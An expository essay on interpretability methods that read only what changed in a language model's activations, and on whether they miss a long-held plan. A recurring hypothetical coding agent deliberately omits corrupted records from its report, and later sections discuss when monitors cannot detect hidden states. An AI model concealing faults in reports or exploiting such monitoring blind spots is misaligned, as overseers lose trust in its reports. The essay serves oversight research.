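# Blind spots of interpretability methods that explain only what changed relative to context

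## What it means to explain a change against a context

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal states as well as its outputs. Much of this work now concerns large language models, whose internal states are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. With many common methods, researchers describe how a state differs from another state, such as the one a moment earlier, the one on a neutral input, or the one in an older version of the same model. The explanation leaves out whatever the two states share. Researchers usually want this, because most of what is shared is repetition. But the explanation could also leave out something important, such as a plan the model formed early and still holds.

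### How a language model uses earlier text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

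Each layer adds something to the activation and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where MLP is the output of a small network that works on each position separately, and Attn is the output of a step called attention. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It runs upwards through the layers at a single position and starts afresh at the next token, so the model has no running state that simply rolls forward through the text.

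*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out that attention is the only part of the architecture that connects one token to another. At each layer, the model computes three shorter vectors from each token's activation: a key, a value and a query. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content that other tokens can use. When the model processes token t, it compares t's query with the key of each token i up to and including t, and gives each token a weight proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d), where d is the number of entries in the key. It then averages the values with these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at t. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the attention cache and adds a new entry for each token.

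In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate the process with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The layers there combine the two names and add what the model has learned about the man. A second attention step then carries "plays basketball" to the last position, where the model uses it. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links of this kind, each carrying 128 numbers, when it processes token 101.

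A model can attend to a distant earlier token as directly as to a near one, provided the cache still holds it. Relaying a state from each token to the next is much harder, because every hop uses up a layer. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) calculated the limit for a coding model with 64 layers. They could put the model's current goal into words only from about layer 40 upwards, which leaves room for 24 hops, but the goal stayed active for well over thirty tokens. They explain this by proposing that the model repeatedly returns to the task description in the prompt and recomputes what remains to be done.

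The cache holds nothing that the activations lack. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream, and that a model produces identical tokens after discarding and recomputing its cache. To save memory, some systems instead drop early tokens permanently. Later tokens have already attended to them, though, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) notes that the dropped tokens' information may persist in those later states.

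### Two instruments for reading activations

A single number in an activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, because models spread concepts over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations in more readable terms. It expresses an activation h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that usually has several times as many directions as h has numbers. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the dictionary and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. These labels need checking, since Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted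 features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

A probe is a simpler device, often no more than one weighted sum, that researchers train to read a single property from activations. For example, a probe trained on activations from many labelled runs might detect whether a program contains an error. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and an elaborate probe may even compute the answer itself. To guard against this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded an agent's planned actions with a probe that predicted all the steps at once, so that it could not infer later steps from its own earlier predictions.

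Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by editing the activation h. If w is the probe's direction, they replace h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component along w, and then run the rest of the model. A change in behaviour is evidence that the information mattered, but the absence of a change is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

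### Reference, increment, level and onset

Suppose a thermometer prints, once a minute, only how much the temperature has changed since the minute before. At 9 a.m. someone opens an oven door and the kitchen jumps from 18 to 30 degrees. The thermometer prints +12, then zeros. A cook who comes in at noon and reads the latest entry sees 0, although the room is still at 30 degrees.

The reference is the temperature a minute ago, which is taken as given and subtracted from the current temperature. The increment is the difference, which the instrument prints. The level is the full temperature, 30 degrees, including everything it shares with the reference. The onset is nine o'clock, when the lasting warmth first entered the record. If the cook knew the starting temperature and had every entry on the strip, she could still recover the level by adding them together.

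Interpretability researchers use several references. Some methods subtract one vector from another. Others condition on the reference, which means they count only what cannot be predicted from it.

- Earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split each activation into a part that they can predict from the activations before it and a part that is new.
- A baseline input. To find out which words or pixels mattered for an output, researchers compare the real input with a neutral one, such as a black image.
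- A second activation. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a describing model receives only the difference between two activations, without the text that led up to them. The set-up resembles a natural language autoencoder, in which one model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds the activation from the words.
- The visible text. Researchers can score a probe only on what it adds to the guesses of someone who has read the transcript.
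- An earlier model. After further training, researchers compare the new version with the old one, for example by training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between their activations.
- The previous step of a run. Someone monitoring an agent can judge each action by what it changes relative to the step before.

The simplest reason to subtract the context is that it leaves less to read. Subtraction also removes a lot of repetition. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Finally, subtraction gives a method credit only for what is new. This matters because, as Barez and colleagues report, a model trained to describe activations may reconstruct the input text and infer its description from that.

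### A plan made at step 2

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to move a customer database to a new system. At step 2 the agent notices that its migration script corrupts some old records, and it plans to leave this out of its report. In steps 3 to 42 it does ordinary work, renaming fields, running tests and fixing an unrelated bug. At step 43 it writes the report without mentioning the corrupted records. The agent may have mentioned its plan in its written reasoning, but the case is harder if it did not. Forty steps is a moderate distance, since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) counts runs of 5 to 30 actions as short and runs of 50 to more than 500 as long.

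Reports with such gaps are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks after it had read either the agent's reports or the full record. It answered 52.0% correctly from the reports and 92.7% from the record. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. In one run, an agent had worked out that changing a password could cause a server error instead of a normal logout for certain user models, but its progress reports did not convey this.

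None of this shows that any agent planned an omission, and testing for that would require a separate experiment. More than half of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured came from matters the reports mentioned in too little detail.

Sen Sharma and colleagues offer one such test, using a definition of a goal from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. In this definition, a goal is a state that the model commits to before it acts, can realise by different means in different surroundings, and keeps while it acts. The researchers read the next sub-task from the outputs of 122 attention heads (the parallel attention units in a layer), and over 90% of their descriptions were right by the time the model reached the indentation that opens a line of code. They then inserted the same vector while the model was working on a program in another language, and it usually carried out the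 sub-task in that language's syntax.

The second half of that procedure is necessary. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model plans nothing. For planning, they require a representation that both causes the later output and shapes the words leading up to it. When one of their models was about to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it already had features for "accountant", and switching these off made the correct article "an" less likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that an encoding of a future token be readable and that subtracting it affect that token. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes models that fail to use information they represent. What a user was trying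 to achieve can be read from their activations, but their default replies don't reflect it until researchers strengthen a closely related direction.

An early-set intent can then be defined, without any claim about consciousness, as a representation that researchers can read from the activations early in a trajectory (the whole sequence of messages, reasoning, actions and results in one run) and edit to change behaviour much later. In the database example, a probe trained on other runs would detect the plan around step 2. If a researcher removed the plan at that point and let the agent carry on, the corrupted records would appear in the report. The probe would have to detect the plan itself rather than knowledge of the fault, which an honest agent also has. The definition drops Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that a plan shape what leads up to its goal, because the forty steps in between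 may be the same with or without the plan.

Direct evidence covers much shorter distances. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied sub-tasks that the prompt spelled out, a few tokens before the model began each one, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger models they tested seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymed couplets. Those were open models far smaller than the leading ones. A plan that lasts forty steps is therefore an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one, because an agent can look up at step 43 what it stored at step 2.

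By the time the agent writes its report, the plan has been part of the background for forty steps. A method that predicts the current activation from earlier ones may well predict the plan too, and so treat it as needing no explanation. A comparison with step 42 subtracts the plan out, because it is present at both steps. The main question is whether an intent can be subtracted out at every point someone examines and still shape what the agent does.

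The main reply is that the plan was new at step 2. The increment at that step contained it because the earlier activations did not, just as the strip in the kitchen showed +12 at nine o'clock. The tokens and the model determine the residual stream, which determines the keys and values, so anyone who has kept the tokens and the model can recompute that step months later.

That is a strong reply, but it is hard to apply. Investigators don't know in advance that step 2 matters, so they have to examine every step with a method that can recognise a plan to omit something before the plan has had any effect. The reply also holds only if the plan began within the run. If training has left an agent with a habit of keeping faults out of its reports, there may be no onset to find at step 2, and the change lies between two versions of the model.

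## What can and cannot be recovered from differences alone

A few simple sequences of numbers are enough to test the reply that every plan was once new. Let x_t be the strength of one feature at token t, and let d_t = x_t − x_{t−1} be its increment. Suppose one person can read only the levels x_t and another can read only the increments d_t. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the same arithmetic applies to any single direction.

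### A step

Suppose the feature is 0 up to token 99, rises to 5 at token 100 and stays there until token 2,000. The increment is 5 at token 100 and 0 everywhere else. Examining the increments at a random 5% of positions gives a 5% chance of catching the rise, and a 95% chance requires examining 95% of positions. Examining the level at just one random position gives about a 95% chance of seeing that the feature is active, because it is active at every position from token 100 onwards.

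Comparing positions that are further apart makes the rise more likely to be found. If the reader compares each sampled position with the one 20 tokens earlier, the rise appears at 20 positions instead of one, and a 5% sample finds it about 64% of the time. If she reads every twentieth token and compares each reading with the one before, she can't miss it. But each difference then includes everything else that changed over those 20 tokens, so it is harder to interpret.

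Real features rarely stay this steady. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how much of a feature's rise remained a given number of tokens after it became active. The rate of decay varied widely between features, and on average it was slower in continuous documents than in text made of unrelated sentences.

The researchers also tested a case that resembles the step: prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. They replayed recorded agent runs through a small monitoring model, trained a probe at the last token of the suspect passage, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast-decaying features gave one of the strongest signals at the passage, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. Slow-decaying features kept a clearer signal at longer distances. The runs included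 only failed attacks, and the signal was in the monitoring model rather than in the agent, so the experiment shows how long a monitor can detect an instruction but not how long an agent holds an intention.

### A slowly varying feature

Many features drift instead of jumping. Take a feature with mean zero and constant variance σ², and let r be the correlation between its values at neighbouring tokens. A linear guess at x_t from the previous value has the form a·x_{t−1}, and its mean squared error is

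E[(x_t − a·x_{t−1})²] = σ²(1 − 2ar + a²)

The remaining variance is smallest at a = r, where it equals σ²(1 − r²), so the best one-step linear predictor leaves a share of 1 − r² of the original variance. Plain subtraction sets a = 1 and leaves a share of 2(1 − r), which is almost the same when r is close to 1.

| Correlation r | Left by the best linear predictor | Left by plain subtraction | Tokens until the correlation halves |
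|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% | 7 |
| 0.99 | about 2% | 2% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 693 |

The last column assumes that the correlation shrinks by the factor r with every further token.

At r = 0.999, the remainder's standard deviation is only about 4.5% of the feature's. A method that sorts features by their share of the remaining variance would rank this feature near the bottom, even if it strongly affects the model's behaviour.

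Intentions may well belong to this slow group. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) divide the influences on a speaker's next word into those tied to the particular word and those that stay the same from word to word, which include "semantics and intent". They trained a fifth of a sparse autoencoder's features to take similar values at adjacent tokens. Probes on this autoencoder identified the subject of an exam question more accurately than probes on standard ones. This is evidence that subject matter stays steady across words, but the steadiness of intent remains an assumption, and it concerns speakers in general rather than plans inside a model.

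Neuroscientists' theories of vision differ on whether the brain subtracts the steady part of its input or keeps it. In predictive coding, each stage of the visual system subtracts what it can predict and passes on only the errors. Under the slowness principle, the system instead picks out whatever changes slowly. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) also favor keeping over subtracting in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*. Units in their model pass on the elements of a scene that help to predict the next moment and discard the rest. They regard slow feature analysis, the best-known method based on slowness, as closely related, because slow features usually help with prediction.

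*Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (Creutzig and Sprekeler, 2008) uses "predictive coding" to mean keeping the information that predicts the next input, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. The paper proves that this kind of coding finds the same components as slow feature analysis for linear maps, a single time step, and Gaussian signals whose statistics are the same when run backwards. For a single component, the two methods' ranking criteria reduce to 2(1 − r) and 1 − r², the quantities in the middle columns of the table. Slow feature analysis looks for components where the first quantity is small, and a method that looks for what is new has the least to report about those components.

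Creutzig and Sprekeler point out, however, that a component can be perfectly predictable without being slow, such as one that flips its sign at every step. Subtracting a linear prediction removes this component completely, whereas subtracting its previous value doubles its size.

Singer and colleagues also distinguish between predictable and predictive. Suppose horizontal bars appear on a screen at random moments and a vertical bar always follows. The horizontal bars are predictive without being predictable, since each one signals that a vertical bar is coming. The database agent's plan at step 2 resembles a horizontal bar, and the omission at step 43 resembles the vertical bar. A method that subtracts predictions would then flag step 2 and pass over step 43. The reply about onsets depends on this, and also on somebody looking at step 2.

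### Adding the increments up

In its strongest form, the reply is an identity:

x_T = x_0 + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T

When the increments are summed, every level between the first and the last cancels, which is why the cook could recover the temperature from her strip. Without the starting value, the sum gives only the change since the start. For example, a feature that stays at 5 and one that stays at 0 have identical increments.

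Errors in the increments also accumulate in the sum. If each increment has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances add, so the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √T after T increments. That is 1 after 100 increments and 5 after 2,500, which is as large as the step the reader hoped to find. A constant bias grows faster, in proportion to T, so a bias of only 0.002 per increment also adds up to 5 after 2,500 increments.

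Whether errors accumulate when differences are summed depends on where the errors come from. If someone measures each level with a small error and then subtracts, neighbouring errors cancel in the sum, leaving only the last error minus the first. Errors accumulate when a method loses something from each increment separately, for instance when a model describes each increment in words and omits the small parts. Measuring the level directly every 100 steps would keep the standard deviation of the accumulated error at or below 1, but that requires information beyond the differences.

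A leak can also limit the growth. Luo and colleagues give each feature a running state

h_t = λ·h_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·a_t

where a_t is the feature's activation at token t and λ, which training sets separately for each feature, is at most 0.999. The state starts at zero, so the starting value is known. If someone added up increments with a similar leak, multiplying the running total by 0.999 before adding each new one, old errors would fade and the standard deviation would level off at about 2.2. But the step would fade too. Of the original 5, only about 0.75 would remain after 1,900 tokens.

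Luo and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it adds up activations rather than increments. If the model's state still carries the earlier information, the same feature can become active again and add to the total. Luo and colleagues suggest that the long-lasting signal in their injection test came from both this reactivation and the slowly fading state.

### What a Kalman filter keeps

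Engineers use a Kalman filter to track a hidden quantity, such as a ship's position, from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate and uses it to forecast the next measurement. The innovation is the actual measurement minus the forecast. For a quantity that normally stays constant, the filter then corrects itself by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + K × innovation

where K, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how noisy the measurements are.

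With a fixed gain of 0.2, the innovation at the step at token 100 is 5, and the filter's estimate moves from 0 to 1. The following innovations are 4, 3.2 and 2.56. By token 120 the innovation has fallen to about 0.06 and the estimate has reached 4.95. The jump is visible in the innovations for a short while and in the estimate from then on.

When the filter's assumptions about the system are correct, successive innovations are uncorrelated and look like noise. Lubana and colleagues similarly assume that the new part of a language model's activation is uncorrelated over time, but the activation as a whole need not be. A navigator steers by the estimate and uses the innovations mainly to correct it, so someone who reads only the new part of a model's state is like a navigator who has a list of recent corrections but doesn't know the ship's position.

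### Disturbances that no monitor can detect

The filter works because its measurements depend on the state. Control theorists have also worked out when measurements are not enough. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed attacks on power grids and water networks. In discrete time, a simple version of their model is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

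y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k)

Here x is the hidden state, y is the sensor output, u is an unknown disturbance, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. A monitor uses y to determine whether u is present. It can be proved that the monitor cannot detect a disturbance if and only if the outputs match those of an undisturbed system that began in some other initial state. This is because a monitor that uses only the outputs must give the same result whenever the outputs are the same.

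Suppose a sensor reports a hidden quantity that halves at every step. The true quantity is 0, but an attacker adds 5 to the first reading, 2.5 to the second, 1.25 to the third and so on. An undisturbed system that started at 5 would give the same readings, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, someone who starts reading at token 101 and sees only increments cannot tell a feature that has just risen to 5 from one that was always at 5.

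An operator who knows that the quantity started at 0 would notice the attack at the first reading. More generally, Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) prove in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* that if the monitor knows the full initial state, only disturbances with no effect on the outputs stay undetectable. They also show that some disturbances escape detection at first but become detectable as more outputs arrive.

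Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor that examines each moment separately, ignoring how measurements at different times relate, cannot detect any disturbance that acts only on the state.

The central argument about matching outputs also applies to language models, since it requires only that a monitor produce the same verdict on the same data. The detailed tests don't carry over because they need a linear system with fixed matrices, and a language model's attention weights depend on its input. The finding that a monitor gains nothing by injecting test signals also depends on linearity, so editing a language model's activations may well expose something that passive reading misses.

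The inputs also differ. An ordinary text model receives only tokens during a run, and a complete log contains all of them, including those the software picked at random. The model computes any plan from these tokens and its own weights, so the plan is not an outside disturbance. The starting text is usually known too, so an investigator with the full log is in the same position as the operator who knows the initial state.

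In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) treated language models as dynamical systems and found that the visible text determines the internal state when it includes the whole context. If there is a hidden system prompt (instructions the provider places before the conversation), different internal states can produce the same visible text, so an observer can't always infer the state from that text. They found such cases in GPT-2 and Llama 2.

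The assumption that the monitor sees only outputs carries over least. Interpretability researchers with access to the model can read every activation, and the activation levels contain a great deal of information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same last-token activations. Rounding a model's numbers can break the guarantee, but otherwise the last activation alone determines the entire prompt.

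Recovering the text in practice is harder than proving that the activations contain it. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every position in one layer. It works forwards through the text, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last activation to future work, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation. Besides, an investigator usually has the text already. She needs an account of how the model interpreted it, which a proof that the information is present does not provide.

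### When "it was new once" does not help

These results leave four situations in which a plan's onset is of little use to an investigator.

A habit left over from training may have no onset in the text. Its feature may be at 5 from the first token, so every increment is zero. The same happens when an instruction comes from a system prompt that the log omits. Examining more steps of the run doesn't help, because the investigator needs either the feature's level or a different reference to compare it with. However, a habit may stay inactive until the agent notices the corrupted records. There is then an increment to find, though the investigator may mistake it for ordinary knowledge of the fault.

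Probably more often, an onset exists but nobody reads it. A monitor that samples 5% of positions misses a one-token step 19 times out of 20. An investigator who still has the tokens and the model can find the onset by taking more readings, and using levels can sharply reduce how many are needed. If the investigator can recognise the plan at the end of the run, they can check whether it is already present at the midpoint, then search the earlier or later half, and so on. If the plan stays readable once it has formed, about 11 readings locate its onset among 2,000 tokens. Someone restricted to the increments between neighbouring tokens might have to read nearly all of them.

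A gradual onset is harder to find, regardless of effort. If the feature climbs evenly from 0 to 5 over 2,000 tokens, each increment is 0.0025, one fortieth of a reading error of 0.1. Adding up all the increments gives 5 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is barely distinguishable from no change. A single reading of the level with the same error would clearly show the change. Alarms that add up small deviations can detect slow drift, but only if the errors do not accumulate as fast.

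The hardest case is information that means little until the model combines it with something it learns later. Suppose the agent notices at step 2 that some old records are corrupted, and reads at step 30 that the client will check only recent ones. Neither increment contains a plan to omit anything. If the agent combines the two facts at step 31, the plan is new at that step, so the reply still works, with a later onset. If it combines them only while writing the report, the plan begins when the omission does, so there is no earlier plan to read.

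When a plan is a combination of other features, whether it counts as new also depends on how powerful the predictor is. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the plan is active exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone carries any information about the plan, and a linear predictor with access to both does no better than chance. A method with such a weak predictor would report the plan as new. A more powerful predictor could compute the plan exactly from the two features, and would therefore class it as predictable at the first token where the model represents it.

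## Splitting activations into a part predicted by context and a new part

Separating old information from new requires choosing a predictor. Temporal Feature Analysis, a method Lubana and colleagues introduced in November 2025, uses a single attention layer to predict as much of each activation as it can from earlier activations, then describes the remainder with a sparse autoencoder. It is a good test of whether a long-held plan could escape notice, because it subtracts the prediction explicitly and keeps both parts.

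### How much of an activation lies in its past

The method grew out of the finding that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. To measure this, Lubana and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the preceding activations that came closest to the current activation x_t. If P projects x_t onto the space of all such sums, the share explained is

Var(P·x_t) / Var(x_t)

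with the variance taken across many texts and added up over the activation's entries. Some of this share comes for free. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two open models they studied, has 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture 500/2,304 of its variance on average, or 22%.

They also chose the weights with access to x_t, so the 80% measures how much of an activation has a counterpart in earlier text. A prediction of x_t made in advance would be less accurate.

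### The split, step by step

Temporal Feature Analysis models each activation as

x_t = x_p,t + x_n,t

where x_p,t is the predictable part and x_n,t is the new part. Both are weighted sums of directions from the same dictionary D, so x_p,t = D·z_p,t and x_n,t = D·z_n,t. The lists of weights, z_p,t and z_n,t, are called codes.

The method multiplies each activation by the transpose of D, sets negative entries to zero and applies a linear map. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the results for all earlier tokens, which yields z_p,t. Next, the method subtracts D·z_p,t from x_t and passes the remainder to a sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest features. These make up z_n,t. Training adjusts all the components together to minimise

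(1/T) Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λ·R(z_n,t) ]

This is the objective of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that the sparsity penalty R applies only to the new code. The predictable code can therefore spread over thousands of features.

Because the current activation supplies the query, x_p,t is a projection onto the past, not a forecast. Suppose two earlier activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current one is (0.9, 0.1). Ignoring the codes for simplicity, the attention layer can give the earlier tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and reproduce x_t exactly, so the new part is zero. A forecast made before token t, with no reason to favor either earlier token, would have been (0.5, 0.5).

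The difference affects the agent that plans at step 2 to leave the corrupted records out of its report. No earlier activation carries the plan, so it should land in the new part. Suppose the plan fades from the activations during the routine work and comes back at step 43, when the agent looks it up. A forecast made at step 42 might well miss the plan's return, and an investigator would notice the error. Temporal Feature Analysis can match the returning plan to step 2 and count it as predictable, so the return may not show up in the new part.

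### Most of the length, little of the variance

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from a layer about halfway through Gemma-2-2B and tested it on stories, web text and code. The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as the ordinary sparse autoencoders they trained for comparison, but its two parts contributed very differently.

| | Predictable part | New part | Ordinary sparse autoencoders |
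|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's norm | 74–81% | 20–26% | – |
| Variance explained | 11–17% | 64–66% | 60–79% |
| Similarity to slow signal | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Similarity to fast signal | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

A part's share of the norm (the vector's length) can differ from its share of the variance, because a component that never changes adds to the length of every activation but not to the variance. For example, suppose the predictable part is always (8, 0) and the new part switches between (0, 2) and (0, −2). The predictable part then makes up 80% of the sum of the two lengths, but all of the variance comes from the new part. Real activations are less extreme because their predictable part varies somewhat.

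The predictable part accounts for only 11–17% of the variance, compared with the 80% that Lubana and colleagues found by projection. They remark that the two results agree, but they are comparing the projection figure with the predictable part's share of the norm, which is about 80%. The attention layer thus leaves the sparse autoencoder much that a weighted sum of past activations could have covered. Some of the background therefore ends up in the part called new, which slightly weakens the worry about hidden plans.

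Variance explained is a poor measure of whether a method has captured a steady plan. A plan that keeps the same strength throughout a run adds nothing to the variance within that run, so a method could miss it completely without lowering its score on that run.

The last two rows of the table come from a separate test on stories. Any sequence of numbers can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves. Lubana and colleagues split the waves in the activations at a frequency that put about half of the signal on each side. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half with the pattern in each code, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The predictable part resembled the slow half, and the new part resembled the fast half.

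"Slow" here means completing less than one cycle every 20 tokens, which is a tenth of the highest frequency a sequence of tokens can contain. The stories were at most 100 tokens long, whereas a plan that lasts forty steps of an agent's work would probably have to persist for thousands of tokens. By the 1 − r² calculation, even more of such a plan should fall into the predictable part, but nobody measured that here.

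### Events, speakers and a map of nine words

To find out what the predictable part contains, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with clear breaks between events and mark where the breaks fell. They compared the codes of every pair of tokens in a story. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across a break, while new codes and those from ordinary sparse autoencoders showed little similarity in either case. When they grouped tokens automatically, the groups based on ordinary autoencoder codes tended to contain repeats of the same word, such as every "and" in the story, whereas those based on predictable codes contained neighbouring tokens from one episode.

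Before comparing the codes, the researchers subtracted their mean to remove globally shared information. This is sensible if the aim is to find event boundaries. But if they took the mean within each story, this would also remove anything that stayed constant throughout the story, such as a persistent intent.

Another experiment used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations between users and an assistant. The researchers projected the codes onto a two-dimensional map. Only the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and it also arranged them smoothly from early to late. A single conversation traced a fairly direct path across the map, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much a curve winds, compared with 25 to 30 for the new part and the ordinary autoencoders. The researchers had trained all their tools on the base version of Gemma, but the activations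 came from a version Google had trained for chat, so the result carried over to a somewhat different model. The map doesn't measure how accurately someone could read the speaker's role, and a probe may still easily detect a role that looks blurred on it.

They also tried sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The model processes "man" before it reaches "the boat", so any trace of the correct reading at that position must exist alongside the wrong one. When they compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, the similarities between phrases stayed about the same in the predictable part but changed markedly in the other codes. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictable part holds the correct reading as well as the wrong one.

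Only the remaining experiment in the paper tested whether the predictable part affects behaviour. The researchers assigned nine unrelated words to the points of a 3 × 3 grid, walked at random between neighbouring points for 500 tokens, and gave the model the list of words. Once the model had read enough of the list, its predictions for the next word followed the grid. The words were placed at random, so the model could only have learned the arrangement from the list. The predictable part showed the grid clearly when projected onto two dimensions, while the other codes showed it only partially.

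The researchers then edited the code at the last token to match a different point on the grid. If the model used this information, its next-word predictions should shift to the neighbours of the new point. Editing the predictable part worked for four of the nine points, while editing ordinary autoencoder features worked for essentially none. The paper's main text reports that only edits to the predictable part worked, but its appendix adds that editing the new part also worked for two of those four points.

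This experiment bears on early-set intent in two ways. First, the model's predictions depended on the grid, which builds up gradually and is therefore hard to find in increments: each step of the walk reveals at most one more connection, so there is no single onset. Second, the edits changed the model's current position on the grid but not the grid itself. The latest word determines that position, but the attention layer can probably also rebuild it from earlier visits, since each word has appeared about 55 times on average by the end of the walk. The predictable part can thus contain information that has only just become relevant, along with information that has been there for a long time.

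### The unlabelled background

Researchers usually have a language model label the features. Lubana and colleagues demonstrated this only for features in the new part, such as those for optimism, manipulation and slang. They present the new part's compatibility with the labelling tools used for ordinary sparse autoencoders as a strength. But they found events and speaker roles in the predicted part, for which they offer no labels. Someone who relied on the labels might see the database agent's plan named at step 2 but not in the forty steps that followed.

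The reply to this objection is that the split discards nothing, so the gap is in the labelling. The method outputs both the predictable part and the new part, and anyone can plot the predictable part, compare it across tokens, edit it or train a probe on it. The story and grid experiments did most of these things.

Closing the gap could be difficult, because the predictable code is dense. Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal Feature Analysis in 2026 and found that the two codes together used about 3,700 of 16,384 features at a typical token in Gemma-2-2B. When they rebuilt activations from only the 320 features that contributed most, the variance explained dropped from 62% to 37%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explained 72% of the variance with 20 features. Someone who read only the most active features would therefore miss much of what Temporal Feature Analysis represents, and naming thousands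 of small contributions at every token is impractical.

There may be a way around this. Lubana and colleagues found that the roughly 2,000 features in the predictable code varied together, so the code effectively varied along only 20 to 30 directions. The new code varied along about 400. Labelling 30 directions would be much easier than labelling 2,000 features, provided the same directions recur across texts.

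Some information also ends up in neither part, since the full method explained 73–79% of the variance. Ordinary sparse autoencoders leave at least as much unexplained, so the whole family of methods shares this weakness. A plan in the unexplained remainder would have no label at any step.

### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders favour fast signals

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes the whole activation, without subtracting the part predicted by context. But its codes were still more similar to the fast half of the signal (0.54) than to the slow half (about 0.35), so a method can evidently neglect the slow half even when it doesn't remove it.

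Lubana and colleagues trace the bias to an assumption in the training objective. Penalising the features used at each token amounts to assuming that the codes have the probability

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × exp(−λR(z_2)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product like this means the codes at different tokens are independent. A feature that has been active for the last hundred tokens is no more likely to be active at the next one than a feature that has never appeared. Training therefore doesn't reward describing a lasting state with a lasting feature.

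The product also implies that every token needs about the same number of features. To test this, the researchers estimated how many independent directions activations use at each position in a text. Their measure is 1/Σλ_i², where λ_i is the share of the signal along direction i. It equals k when the signal spreads evenly over k directions. The measure rose steadily through the text, but stayed nearly flat when they shuffled the positions. Activations late in a text therefore contain more to describe, but the autoencoder still describes them with the same number of features.

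They also prove that if activations vary smoothly in more directions than the autoencoder may use at once, an autoencoder that still reconstructs them accurately must switch between different sets of features, even for activations that lie close together. A state that changes slowly can then appear as a series of unrelated features turning on and off. For example, someone reading the feature labels might see a dozen brief events where the model represented one gradually changing plan.

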